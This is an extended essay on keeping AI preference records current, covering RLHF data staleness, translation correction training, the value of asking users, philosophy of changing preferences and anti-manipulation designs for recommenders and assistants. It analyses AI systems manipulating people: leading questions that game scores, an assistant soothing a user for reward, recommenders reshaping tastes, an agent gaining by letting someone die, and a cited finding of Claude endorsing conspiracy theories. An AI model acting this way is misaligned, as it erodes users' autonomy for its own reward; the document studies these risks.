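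The people in these experiments were simulated, so they could score an imagined trap as reliably as a real one. A real person like Alice may not know how she would weigh sugar against her health until she has to. The questions are also limited to situations the world model can generate, so a model built from 2018 data would probably not have produced any about lockdowns. The method works best for dangers that designers can already simulate but don't want to encounter in reality.

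Requesting judgements where reward models disagree has since become useful for language models. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) had a model write 16 replies to each prompt, compared the predictions of 100 slightly different reward models, and requested a judgement on the pair of replies where those predictions varied most. In one example, the prompt asked whether a remark about getting water from vegetables was positive or negative. A choice between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." would teach the reward model almost nothing, but a choice between "positive" and "Neutral." would resolve something it was uncertain about.

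This method improves the choice of replies, but the prompts still come from an existing collection of about 200,000. Asghari and colleagues leave the choice of prompts to future work. If nobody has written a prompt about Alice's new circumstances, better questions about her old ones will be of limited help.

### Old judgements of a newer system

Preference data can go out of date before a system is released. Training moves the policy away from the model whose replies people compared, so the reward model ends up scoring replies unlike any those people judged.

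Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that more judgements of the old replies would not fix this. A reward model is simpler than the people it imitates, so it can't match them everywhere, and training makes it most accurate on the kind of reply it has seen. Similarly, a straight line fitted to part of a curve will be wrong further along, however many points one collects from that part. When a language model is trained to raise the reward model's score, the score can keep rising while the replies stop improving or get worse.

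Their partial remedy is to give more weight to old comparisons that resemble what the system writes now. For a comparison between replies A and B,

weight = (new probability of A / old probability of A) × (new probability of B / old probability of B)

If the current policy is three times as likely as the earlier one to write reply A and half as likely to write reply B, the comparison between them is given one and a half times the weight. Repeating this reweighting at intervals during training improved results on a summarisation task and a chatbot task without new judgements. But the formula assumes that people would still choose the same reply, so it corrects for changes in the system but not for changes in people's preferences. It also becomes less reliable as the policy moves further from the earlier one, because a few old comparisons then get most of the weight.

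Old data are harder to use when the new system is already better than the examples people preferred. In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) describe this problem at Amazon's translation service. The service had many human corrections of an older system's translations, but a newer model's translations were better than the corrected ones in most respects. The corrections were still useful in a few respects, such as following the company's style guide. Dhaipule and colleagues call preference data stale when a substantial share of the examples are like these corrections.

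The corrections also kept some of the old system's wording, because translators had edited its drafts instead of translating from scratch. In the Hindi training data, 55% of the corrections were closer in wording to the old system's translation, and 24% were closer to the newer model's.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to use such data, trains a model on pairs of texts without a separate reward model. It makes the preferred text more likely relative to the rejected one, but does not check whether the preferred text is better than what the model would have written. StalePO makes both old texts less likely, especially the rejected one. It also penalises the model for becoming less likely to produce its original translation, and limits how far its predictions can shift at each word or part of a word. The model is meant to learn which mistakes to avoid without copying the corrections.

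The share of Hindi segments that passed all seven automated quality checks changed as follows:

| Training method | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Imitate the corrections | +1.8 |
| DPO | −0.4 |
| Make both old texts less likely | +0.6 |
| The same, while protecting the model's original translation | +7.4 |
| StalePO | +14.9 |

Professional translators checked a sample and found a gain of 13.8 points. For Turkish, the gain was 4.6 points by automated measurement, which no human checked. But StalePO also lowered the share of Hindi segments that passed the accuracy check by 5.4 points, or 3.5 by the translators' count. The researchers had also selected Hindi corrections that improved style and punctuation, so they already had a good idea of what a model could still learn from the old data. A newer model can't learn anything from the corrections if it already beats them in every respect.

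The same corrections were misleading as a test of translation quality. On BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a translation matches a reference text, the untrained model scored 37.4, the model that imitated the corrections scored 45.8, and StalePO scored 36.4. A company that used its old record to choose a system would have picked the imitating model over StalePO, which produced the best translations.

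### Closed data against fresh judgements

Most preference training still uses comparisons that developers collect once, according to *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025). The comparison by Asghari and colleagues gives some idea of what this costs. They trained Gemma, a fairly small Google language model, in four ways:

- **Closed:** every comparison used replies from the starting model.
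- **Periodic:** after every 25,600 comparisons, they retrained the system and used it to write the next replies.
- **Online:** they updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons.
- **Online with chosen questions:** they also selected the pairs of replies on which the reward models disagreed most.

All three methods with newer replies did better than closed training. With chosen questions, the system needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match what closed training achieved with 200,000. The paper projects a thousandfold advantage at a million comparisons, but that estimate extends fitted curves well beyond the data.

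A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model, stood in for the people, and its preferences never changed, so none of the advantage can come from keeping up with changing people. The advantage comes from judging the system's current replies and asking better questions, and a company can do both before release. Paid raters can judge each new batch of replies during training, and the record can close on the day the assistant is released. A fixed record can therefore avoid much of the problem of going out of date in this way, but every later version needs new judgements from people who have by then used the earlier ones.

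*Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey of these methods, notes that fresh replies help because they reveal mistakes that old comparisons don't. A reward model may rank two clumsy replies correctly but two polished ones incorrectly, and nobody will notice the error until someone judges the polished ones.

Closed data can still be useful. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) found that starting from old comparisons consistently improved later learning from new ones, especially when the learner had information about the original rater's competence. *OffSeeker* (2026) used a closed set of about 21,000 pairs to train an agent for long research tasks because online training would have been expensive. Those pairs were not old, since they came from an earlier stage of the same model.

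### What an agent loses when it cannot ask

Even a carefully prepared record leaves some questions open, and an agent that learns nothing after the cutoff can't ask about them when they come up. *DialFRED* (2022), which studied agents that can ask questions during household tasks, offers a way to measure this loss. An agent earned 1 point for completing a task and lost 0.05 for each question, a smaller amount for each step, and an extra amount for invalid questions.

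Suppose Alice's assistant has to cook one of two dinners, and its record makes it 70% sure which one she wants. If it earns 1 point for the right dinner and nothing for the wrong one, acting on the record earns 0.70 on average. If it asks first and her answer is reliable, it earns 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. Being able to ask is worth 0.25 points here. The value depends on how sure the assistant already is:

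| Chance that the record is right | Act on the record | Ask first | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.97 | 0.95 | −0.02 |
| 85% | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.45 |

If an ageing record moves the assistant down this table, the loss from being unable to ask grows. An assistant that is allowed to ask still won't do so if its confidence stays at 97% when its true chance of being right has dropped to 60%, and it will lose the same 0.35 points as an assistant that can't ask. Permission to ask is therefore much more useful if the assistant also becomes less confident as its evidence gets older.

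Asking everything in advance is a poor substitute for asking when an uncertainty arises. Suppose there are 20 such uncertainties about Alice, and only one will matter. Each question deducts 0.05 points, so settling all 20 before the cutoff deducts 20 × 0.05 = 1 point, which is as much as the task is worth. Waiting to see which one arises and asking only about that deducts 0.05. Advance questions make more sense when the answers will be useful many times, or when a mistake would be too dangerous to risk.

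The benefit of continued feedback also depends on the quality of the starting record. Roy, Capponi and Goyal (2026), in *PREFER*, built a system that selects product reviews to suit a particular shopper. In a simulation with fixed preferences, they scored how well the selections matched what the shopper wanted. A version that learned from the shopper's ratings scored 0.398, and a version that never updated scored 0.101. This mostly shows that knowing something about a shopper is better than knowing nothing. When the system started instead from a profile based on a person's past reviews, which was already very close to the target, further feedback improved the match by only about 0.003. So while preferences stay the same, a system with a good record may lose very little by not updating it. In another simulation, the shopper's preferences shifted from one product feature to another, and the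 learning system followed with a delay.

Asking also gives the assistant a way to influence the answer. Suppose it cooks pasta successfully 95% of the time and curry 70% of the time, and Alice is equally likely to want either. If it asks a neutral question and cooks whatever she picks, it succeeds 82.5% of the time. If a leading question such as "Shall I make the pasta?" raises the chance that she picks pasta to 70%, it succeeds 87.5% of the time. Leading her improves the assistant's score only if it is scored on what she picks rather than what she wanted before it asked.

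## Which changes of preference deserve to be followed

If an assistant can ask Alice what she wants, her answer will sometimes contradict its record, and its designers have to decide which should count. Hibbard's design judges the future by the values people held at a cutoff, but he did not want those values to count for ever. He expected people to keep changing as they became richer, more intelligent and better educated, and wrote that they would regard it as a catastrophe if AI systems ran the world to serve their old values. His example was the prejudices of past centuries, which few people would want to govern the world today.

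Gallup's polls on interracial marriage since 1958 support Hibbard's example. But Hibbard judges old values by new ones, and many people in 1958 might have seen the later change as a decline. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) considers whether people should assume that experience will make them wiser or that their ideals will decay, and he finds neither assumption more likely in general. As an example of decay, he mentions poets who choose worse poems for each new edition of their selected works. So Hibbard's argument gives good reason to think some changes are worth following, but it doesn't help anyone recognise them.

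Deciding which changes of preference to follow is hard partly because a list of preferences leaves out people's reasons. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) that if a system represents values only as a ranking of outcomes, a society's rejection of slavery looks like an arbitrary change of taste.

London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, offer a more general argument against freezing. Standard decision theory allows for uncertainty about facts but assumes that people's values are fixed. Under this theory, free information never makes a rational person's decisions worse on average. London and Mohseni extend the theory to people who refine their values, and prove a corresponding theorem about the value of refinement. For example, Alice might learn to distinguish eating out of boredom from eating because she enjoys the company,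 and then make better choices about both. But the theorem covers only refinement, which is the most welcome kind of change, so it gives no reason to accept a preference that someone else has manipulated.

### Alice takes back her request

In Carroll and colleagues' example, Alice tells her assistant to disregard her earlier request about unhealthy food and help her order fast food. Philosophers who have written about changing preferences would disagree about how to treat her new request, mainly because they ask different questions about why she changed.

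Parfit asks whether people have any reason to fulfil desires they no longer have. Some desires are conditional on their own persistence. Someone who plans to swim when the moon rises may want to do so only if they still feel like it then. Alice's request was not conditional in this way, because she made it for exactly the times when she would want something else. In a harder case, Parfit imagines paying for fifty years into a fund to save Venice, and wanting the city saved even if he later stops caring. A new passion then makes him stop caring. If all the desires of a lifetime counted equally, he might have to keep paying for something he will never want again, which he thinks is an embarrassing conclusion for any theory.

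Parfit thinks it matters how the desire disappeared. If Alice has decided that she used to worry too much about her health, her old request rested on a judgement she now rejects, and she can rationally ignore it. Parfit makes an exception for changes that people regard as corruption. If she still thinks her health matters more but badly wants a burger, her judgement hasn't changed, and the old request still expresses it. Desires can also fade without any change of judgement, and Parfit finds it hard to believe that these still give people reasons. Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, doubts his case for this.

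All this concerns what Alice has reason to do. Whether anyone else may hold her to it is a separate question. Parfit notes that people may think it wrong to override someone's present desires, even for their own good, because this infringes their autonomy.

The philosopher L. A. Paul distinguishes two kinds of transformation, in definitions quoted by Friedman (2015) in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*. An epistemic transformation teaches people something they could not have learned without having the experience, and a personal one substantially revises their core preferences or their sense of who they are. Falling in love for the first time can do both, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*. After six months of refusals, Alice knows what it is like to turn down every birthday cake. She could not have known this when she made the request,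 so no earlier record could contain it. Tomašev and colleagues draw on Paul's work to warn that anchoring people to their present values may prevent such experiences.

This favours listening to Alice now, but not conclusively. In a year, she may be glad of what the assistant did whether it keeps refusing or gives in. *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) argues that people's own later judgement is indeterminate for life-changing decisions, because they might be happy either way.

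The philosopher Richard Pettigrew treats a person as a collective of successive selves. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), on the website Open for Debate, he argues that the present self makes decisions on behalf of them all. It must give some weight to future selves, because its decisions affect them, and to past selves if it owes them for sacrifices they made. Alice may owe something to the self who gave up fast food and left her healthier. These invented scores illustrate the method:

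| | Assistant keeps refusing | Assistant gives in |
|---|---|---|
| Alice when she made the request | 10 | 0 |
| Alice now | 2 | 8 |
| Alice in ten years | 9 | 5 |

If the three selves have weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, refusing scores 5.7 and giving in scores 5.5. Moving 0.1 of weight from the past self to the present one changes the scores to 4.9 and 6.3, so the assistant should now give in. Pettigrew acknowledges that the obligations between selves leave a lot of freedom in setting the weights. A fixed record gives all the weight to the top row, which is hard to justify on this account. But the method also needs a way to exclude selves that result from manipulation, because if the assistant has talked Alice into her present scores, counting them rewards it for doing so.

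*Sour Grapes* (1983), by the political theorist Jon Elster, discusses preferences that adapt, without people noticing, to what they can get. The title comes from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If Alice loses her job and can no longer afford fresh food, she may find it easier to stop caring about her health. Elster suggests that such preferences tend to reverse when the lost options return, while preferences learned from experience tend to last. The assistant can also cause this kind of change by limiting what Alice can get. If it refuses her every burger for years, she may come to believe she never liked them, and her contentment will seem to show that the assistant was right to refuse.

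In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard describes how people work toward values they cannot yet fully appreciate. When Alice makes her request, she may not enjoy healthy food but may suspect that people who do have discovered something worthwhile. If she withdraws the request after a week, she has probably given up. But if she withdraws it after two years, when she loves cooking and can eat an occasional burger without sliding back, she no longer needs the rule. An assistant that kept refusing then would be mistaking a temporary aid for her goal.

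### Four tests of legitimacy

Nora Ammann argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that AI systems should neither cause value change illegitimately nor prevent legitimate value change. For Ammann, legitimacy depends on how a change came about. This is separate from whether the new values are better, which a person would judge differently by the old values than by the new ones.

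Freezing mainly addresses the first half of Ammann's requirement and can easily violate the second. Ammann worries that spelling out values in measurable terms narrows what people notice. For example, grades can draw students' attention away from curiosity. Systems that pursue fixed measures more effectively would make this worse. If Alice's assistant only suggests meals that fit her old rule, she has fewer chances to discover what the rule left out.

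Designers could apply several tests to Alice's change of mind. They could ask whether her earlier self would approve of it, whether her later self does, whether she steered the process herself and could have stopped it, and whether the new preference would survive full information. Consider how these work in three cases:

- **Recovery:** an eating disorder prompted the original request, and Alice has since chosen treatment and recovered.
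- **Soothing:** the assistant earns reward when Alice is satisfied, and it has spent months calming her worries about her health.
- **Grief:** Alice's sister dies suddenly, and Alice finds that she cares less about a long life and more about relaxed meals with her family.

| | Recovery | Soothing | Grief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would earlier Alice approve? | No | No | No |
| Does later Alice approve? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
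| Did she steer the change, and could she have stopped it? | Yes | No | No |
| Would it survive full information? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Would most people accept it as legitimate? | Yes | No | Yes |

Soothing and grief get the same four results, but most people would presumably accept only the change that came from grief. Any rule that uses only these results will therefore misjudge at least one of the two cases.

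Whether Alice's earlier self would approve of a change is a poor test here, because she asked the assistant to refuse *any* later request. Her earlier self objects even to her recovery, so the test gives the same result as following the fixed record. One could instead ask which preferences she would prefer to have, but Pettigrew (2021) points out in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that these higher-order preferences often change along with the ordinary ones.

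A nudge is a way of presenting a choice that makes people more likely to choose well. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed testing nudges by whether the person's later self approves. In *Nudging for changing selves* (2022), Pettigrew objects with the example of someone who prefers to remain childless until the government nudges them into adopting. The new parent loves the child and is glad of the nudge, but only because the nudge changed what they value. The soothed Alice's approval is likewise sincere but a product of the manipulation.

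Real conversations show how much this test could miss. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found that some users had sent messages the AI wrote for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others had adopted conspiracy theories the AI endorsed and acted on them. The test would identify the first group, but it would identify the believers only if they later stopped believing. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand risked severely distorting the user's picture of reality, but that is still a lot of people when hundreds of millions use chatbots.

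Pettigrew considers requiring approval both before and after the change, and argues that this fails too. In Alice's case it would rule out her recovery.

Ammann's own proposal is to judge a change of preference by the process behind it, particularly by whether people determine that process themselves and can correct its course. Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something and keeps going to concerts until he enjoys them. Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. Finley watches whatever a recommender system serves up, which Ammann considers an unclear case. The test works well for Daniel and Elsa, but it goes wrong with grief, which nobody chooses or can stop at will. It can also be too lenient. Alice might freely choose an assistant she could leave at any time, but its reassurance could gradually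 remove her wish to leave.

Ammann offers the proposal as a starting point. One could also ask whether whoever caused the change stood to gain from it, which would distinguish soothing from grief. But a gym also gains when a new member starts to love exercise, and few people would call that change illegitimate because of that.

The full-information test works best when manipulation relies on false beliefs. It would expose an assistant that told Alice burgers were good for her heart. In the soothing case, though, she could know every relevant medical fact, as well as what the assistant did and why, and still not mind. The assistant changed how much she cares, and more facts may not change that back.

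Edelman and colleagues add that someone has to make a value judgement about what counts as full information. Pettigrew finds a similar problem in tests that correct people's irrational thinking. Suppose a nudge would get someone to raise their monthly pension contribution from £140 to £200, and they object because they care much less about their distant future. The result of the test depends on whether the tester considers this attitude irrational. The same is true for Alice if she cares little about her health at seventy.

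Edelman and colleagues also discuss a possible test of whether a new value corrects an error or omission in the old one. This at least takes Alice's reasons into account. After her sister's death, she can say that her rule ignored the pleasure of eating with her family. But the soothed Alice could say the same, and an assistant that talks to her every day could easily give her that explanation.

### What behaviour leaves out

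An assistant may observe only that Alice cancelled her rule and ordered a burger. Edelman and colleagues note that putting a career before relationships looks the same whether it comes from ambition or social pressure. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that hunger, arousal, scarcity and mental load can change what people want at a given moment.

The timing of her request can help identify states that pass quickly. Suppose the assistant initially assigns equal probability to tiredness and reflection as explanations for the withdrawal. If 60% of tired withdrawals but only 20% of considered withdrawals happen around midnight, a withdrawal at midnight raises the probability of tiredness to 75%. That probability rises further if she restores the rule the next morning.

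Timing doesn't help the assistant tell lasting pressure from a considered change of mind. If Alice is permanently overworked, or her partner makes fun of her diet, she may order burgers as steadily as someone who has thought the matter through. When both explanations predict the same orders, the orders aren't evidence for either, so an assistant that starts at 50% is still at 50% after a thousand of them. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about people's wants and mistakes also implies that more observations of this kind don't help.

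The two explanations call for opposite responses. Keswani and colleagues suggest reweighting the data when a change is legitimate and using methods that resist noise when it is not. A designer who picks the wrong explanation will either discard Alice's considered decision or have the assistant treat the effects of a bad week as her lasting preference. Asking her for her reasons should help, but people often misdescribe their motives, and a partner who can influence what she eats can probably also influence the reasons she gives.

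### In defence of the earlier self

People sometimes have good reason to want an assistant that ignores their later wishes. Parfit describes a bias towards the near, in which people discount rewards more steeply over the near future than over the distant future. One common formula divides a reward by one plus the delay. Suppose a burger on Friday is worth 5 to Alice and feeling well on Sunday is worth 10:

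| When Alice decides | Burger on Friday | Feeling well on Sunday |
|---|---|---|
| A week before Friday | 5 / 8 ≈ 0.6 | 10 / 10 = 1.0 |
| On Friday | 5 / 1 = 5.0 | 10 / 3 ≈ 3.3 |

A week ahead, she prefers feeling well on Sunday to eating the burger. On Friday she prefers the burger, although she has learned nothing new about either. If she had discounted both rewards at a constant rate, her preference would not have reversed.

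Pettigrew uses an example about social media to analyse the case for binding oneself, and the same reasoning applies to food. Alice would most like to eat one slice of pizza. Her second choice is to eat none, and her last is to eat the whole pizza. She knows that after one slice she will want the rest, and that she will regret eating it. If nothing can stop her, her best plan is to eat none. If she can arrange in advance for someone to take the pizza away, she can have her one slice, less any trouble or expense the arrangement involves. An assistant that returned the pizza as soon as she asked would not help her stop at one slice.

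This defence works best for temptations, where the old preference soon returns. Pettigrew treats lasting changes, such as those that follow parenthood or a serious illness, as a separate problem. He considers a theory on which people should always stick to the plan that looked best when they made it. People would then have to follow the first whole-life plan they were able to make, and he sees no reason to give "the dead hand of the past" so much control. Alice's request has no end date, so it could begin as protection against temptation and turn into a lifelong plan of this kind. She did at least choose it, whereas a company that closes the record for all its users also binds people who never asked for that.

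There is also a case for freezing that doesn't assume the earlier self was wiser. Let p be the share of changes that are legitimate, L the harm from ignoring a legitimate change, and M the harm from following a manipulated one. If nobody can tell them apart, the assistant should follow them all only when

p × L > (1 − p) × M

Suppose that ignoring a legitimate change does 1 unit of harm and following an illegitimate one does 5. If 90% of changes are legitimate, following them all is better, because it does an average of 0.5 units of harm per change, compared with 0.9 for ignoring them all. But once the assistant follows every change, it can gain by causing changes that suit it. If this lowers the legitimate share to 50%, following every change does an average of 2.5 units of harm, compared with 0.5 for ignoring them all.

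The harm from using a fixed record depends on how far people's preferences have legitimately changed since it was made, and the assistant gains nothing from increasing that harm. If the assistant instead keeps learning from people's current preferences, the harm can grow as it gets better at persuasion. So while nobody has a reliable test for telling legitimate changes from manipulated ones, accepting the known error of a fixed record may be safer.

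Hibbard accepted that letting an agent's values change is risky, but he thought it riskier to let them differ badly from people's. He gave no estimate of either risk, and which is greater probably depends on how long the agent's values stay frozen and how much harm a mistake would do. Freezing them for a month would usually do little harm, but freezing them for a century could preserve the prejudices he had in mind.

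For something as minor as a burger, the assistant should probably go by what Alice wants now by default. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Sunstein, 2020) proposes that regulators generally respect choices that mainly affect the chooser, provided people are well informed and reasonably free from bias. An assistant that followed this rule might order the burger at noon, but at midnight it might first remind her of her earlier request. The case for holding her to her earlier wishes is much stronger if she suddenly asks the assistant to take over all her decisions, because she may not be able to undo that later and the assistant may have given her the idea.

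## Ways to update the record without inviting manipulation

A company that can't reliably tell legitimate changes of preference from manipulated ones needs other safeguards when it updates its record. It can control where the new evidence comes from, or set the system's goal so that the system gains nothing by influencing that evidence. Most methods protect only partly against manipulation, and the safest ones let in very little new evidence.

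### Renewal on a schedule

The simplest method is to replace the fixed record with a new one at regular intervals. Hibbard's acting agent would do this, perhaps at every step, by relearning its model of people and judging the future by their values at the time of relearning. This is consistent with his proof that an ideal agent won't choose to change its own goal, because the proof covers only changes that the agent selects because they score well by its current goal. Hibbard makes renewal part of the agent's definition, so it happens whether or not it scores well by the current goal.

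When the record is renewed on a set date, the agent cannot control whether renewal happens, but its actions still affect what people want by then. Whether it has a reason to influence them depends on how it plans. If it scores the time after renewal by whatever target is then in force, it has a reason to move people toward the preference that is easiest to serve. If it expects the renewal but scores that time by its current target, it has a reason to stop people changing their minds. Planning as though the current target will last, as in Everitt and colleagues' design, removes both reasons.

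Hibbard's equations add up future scores using the current target, which removes the incentive to make people easier to serve. It is harder to remove the incentive to keep people as they are, because an accurate model of the world would include the engineers who will update the target.

Carroll and colleagues object that renewing the record may only confirm changes that have already happened, because someone like the converted Bob will ask for more of the same. They also consider the extreme case of a system that adopts the person's current preferences at every step and plans as though they were permanent. It stops encouraging Derek once he dislikes being a poet, and it stops showing readers clickbait once they are disillusioned. But once Bob is converted, it keeps showing him conspiracy material. Frequent renewal therefore helps people who regret a change but not those who are content with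 it, as successfully manipulated people would be.

An assistant can affect the next record even if it has no incentive to influence anyone. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak. If Alice has spent a year choosing from dinners the assistant suggested, her updated record will partly reflect those suggestions.

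Renewing the record also requires deciding whose values count, since people die and others are born. Suppose nine people rate a future at 0.9 and one rates it at 0.1, for an average of 0.82. If the agent dropped people from the average once it predicted their deaths, it could raise the average to 0.90 by letting the tenth person die. Hibbard therefore gives the dead a score of zero, so that this death would lower the average to 0.81. He suggests that the people already included decide by consensus whom to add, so that, at least formally, the agent does not make that decision.

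### Preferences as they would have developed anyway

Another approach is to estimate how people's preferences would have changed without the system, and to update the record only by that much. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) call these changes natural preference shifts. Ideally, they would observe users who could see all the available content and were fully in control of how their own tastes developed. No such users exist, so they approximate this ideal with a recommender that shows items at random.

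The method starts from ordinary logs of what people saw and what they chose. A neural network learns from these to predict each person's next preferences. The researchers then run the network forward to simulate how the same people would change under a recommender that nobody has released yet, or under the random one. Finally, they train a new recommender on the sum of three scores:

engagement by current preferences + engagement by initial preferences + engagement by natural preferences

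The second and third scores measure how much people would have liked the chosen items if they had kept their original tastes, or if their tastes had developed under random recommendations.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tested this on simulated users, because real users' preferences can't be observed directly. Each user's taste was a direction on a circle. In two regions of the circle, users chose more predictably, so a recommender could earn more engagement by moving them there. The results under each score were:

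| Score | Short-sighted recommender | Long-horizon recommender | Long-horizon, trained on all three scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| By current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total, before rounding | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time. It got the most engagement, but mostly by giving people tastes they would not otherwise have had. Its total score was 35% below that of the short-sighted recommender, which was 40% below that of the recommender trained on all three scores. That last recommender got about 30% less engagement than the unrestricted long-horizon one.

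The 40% figure is less impressive than it looks, because the winning recommender was the only one of the three trained to maximise the total. A more useful test covers the case where nobody knows users' true preferences. The researchers trained two long-horizon recommenders entirely on the network's simulated users, then judged both by the network's estimates and by the truth. The network estimated a total of 7.17 for the unrestricted recommender, when the true figure was 3.36, and 15.15 for the restricted one, when the true figure was 15.52. It ranked them correctly, but its estimate for the unrestricted, manipulative recommender was more than twice the true total, and an error of that size could hide a milder form of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues also designed the simulation so that a long-horizon recommender would score higher by changing users, which may not be true everywhere.

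The system can't raise its score by shaping natural preferences, because they depend on what would have happened without it. But a third of its score still comes from current preferences, so it still has some incentive to change those, though a weaker one. A designer could use only natural preferences, which is one of the eight objectives in the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues. If Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant, then under this objective only the ambition counts, and the assistant pushes him into poetry. The system also gets no credit for helping people develop better preferences than they would have reached alone, which is a serious drawback for a tutor or a therapy chatbot.

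Like any recent record, the logs also come from people whom earlier recommenders may already have changed.

### Comparison groups and why they run out

Predictions about people unaffected by an assistant are easier to trust if some such people exist. A company could withhold its assistant from a randomly chosen 1% of applicants for a year and collect its new evidence from them. Withholding the assistant would also remove the influence of its earlier answers, whereas an erasure event hides only one answer from someone who has read many others.

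Suppose that in January 60% of both the assistant's users and the comparison group prefer frank answers to flattering ones. By December the figure is 48% among users and 56% in the comparison group. The difference suggests that the assistant caused eight points of the fall among users, and that the other four would have happened anyway. The company would then update its record to 56%. This evidence is recent, comes from real people and doesn't depend on a model of how preferences develop.

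However, the company would also discard any change in users that came from learning something true from the assistant. People in the comparison group also can't report what others discover only by using it. They can rate sample answers, but they don't know what it is like to depend on the assistant for a year.

Non-users also talk to users. In the model of personal assistants by Tomašev and colleagues, friends pull people's values toward their own, and by default this pull is as strong as that of a person's own experience. If the assistant permanently shifts the values of all of a non-user's friends by one unit, the non-user's values eventually shift by half a unit. Comparing users with non-users would then detect only half of the assistant's effect, and the other half would enter the record as natural change. A system scored on that record could therefore still gain by influencing non-users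 through their friends.

As more people use AI, it becomes harder to find enough non-users to survey. Estimating a percentage to within about three points takes roughly 1,000 people. Finding that many non-users requires surveying 5,000 adults if one in five avoids AI, but 100,000 if only one in a hundred does. The remaining non-users will also be unusual, since many of them will have no access to AI or will object to it on principle, and their values may be a poor guide to everyone else's.

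Randomly assigning people to go without an assistant keeps the comparison group from being made up of unusual people, but its members can still use another company's assistant. Keeping them from using any assistant would require companies to cooperate, and the group would have to manage without a tool that everyone around them uses. Companies could instead delay a release in randomly chosen towns, which would also reduce contact between users and non-users. Once the release is complete, researchers can still compare people using a new version with people using the old one, but this measures only the difference between the two versions' effects.

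### Requiring every version of a person to agree

A designer could limit what the system may do while a person's preferences conflict, instead of choosing which of them to record. Carroll and colleagues examine two such limits in their 2024 paper.

One lets the system serve people's current preferences, provided it leaves the course of those preferences exactly as it would have been under inaction. The other allows influence, but only if every version of the person that could come about would prefer the result to inaction. Formally, a policy π is unambiguously desirable if

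expected score of π by R_θ ≥ expected score of inaction by R_θ, for every reachable state θ

Among the policies that pass, the system then picks one that can't be improved for any version of the person without making it worse for another.

Both limits protect the evidence well. Under the requirement of agreement, a system gains nothing by converting Bob, because natural Bob keeps his veto after he has changed. New evidence about people can reveal further versions of them, but each version only adds a veto. In their examples, the best policies under these two limits and under the objective based on natural preferences are:

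| Example | Natural preferences | No effect on preferences | Every version agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob and the conspiracy material | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Derek the poet | Encourage poetry | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| A reader offered clickbait | Show clickbait | Show ordinary news | Show ordinary news |
| Diana on the couch | Don't nudge | Don't nudge | Don't nudge |
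| Charlie's drinking water | Make him aim for three units | Do nothing | Make him aim for three units |

Ordinary news counts as inaction here, so the ban on affecting preferences permits only inaction in all five cases, and the requirement of agreement permits only inaction in four. Natural Bob objects to every exposure, and his objection stands however much Bob would enjoy the result later. Diana's tired self can likewise veto the nudge.

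Charlie is the exception, and his case shows that agreement isn't always reassuring. The system makes him anxious about dehydration so that he will drink more. Every version of Charlie prefers this result to inaction, including the anxious one, who would worry even more if he drank less, so the requirement allows the system to frighten him. Charlie can't object to how the system changed him because the model's reward functions can't assign a value to a change of preferences in itself.

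Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action meets the requirement, designers should consider whether to build the system at all. That seems right for a system that could reshape someone's politics, but it is too strict for an assistant that orders dinner, because almost any meal would displease some person Alice might become. The requirement is more useful as a condition on rare and drastic actions, such as taking over all of someone's decisions, where doing nothing is usually acceptable.

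### Projecting change from the old record

If a record covers several centuries, a system might also learn from it how values change and extend the pattern beyond the cutoff. In 2024 Tianyi Qiu, the first author of *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, and other researchers released ProgressGym, a set of tests for such methods. It includes nine centuries of historical text and language models trained on text from different periods. One task is to predict how values will change next.

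Designers can update the record by projecting its pattern of change forward, which adds no new evidence for the system to shape. If they also fix the rule for extending the pattern, the projected values are as safe from manipulation as the record itself. Researchers can test such a rule on the past, for example by ending the record in 1900 and comparing the projection for 1950 with what people valued then.

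Passing this test would show that the rule predicts change, not that the change deserves to be followed. A projection made during a period of growing intolerance would predict more intolerance. Old texts also come mostly from the minority who could write and whose work others chose to preserve. As the polls on same-sex marriage and the death penalty showed, even a trend that has lasted for decades can reverse soon after the record closes.

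In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, proposed a different kind of projection, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. An AI system would start from people as they are and work out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. This method extrapolates from people's reasons rather than from historical trends, so it could in principle reject a prejudice that was still spreading when the record closed.

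Like a projection from history, this idealised reflection starts from a snapshot that the system can't alter. But nobody can check the result by waiting, because the idealised people never exist. Long chains of reasoning also accumulate errors. If a simulated reflection had 20 steps, each dependent on the one before and correct 95% of the time, the whole chain would be correct only about 36% of the time.

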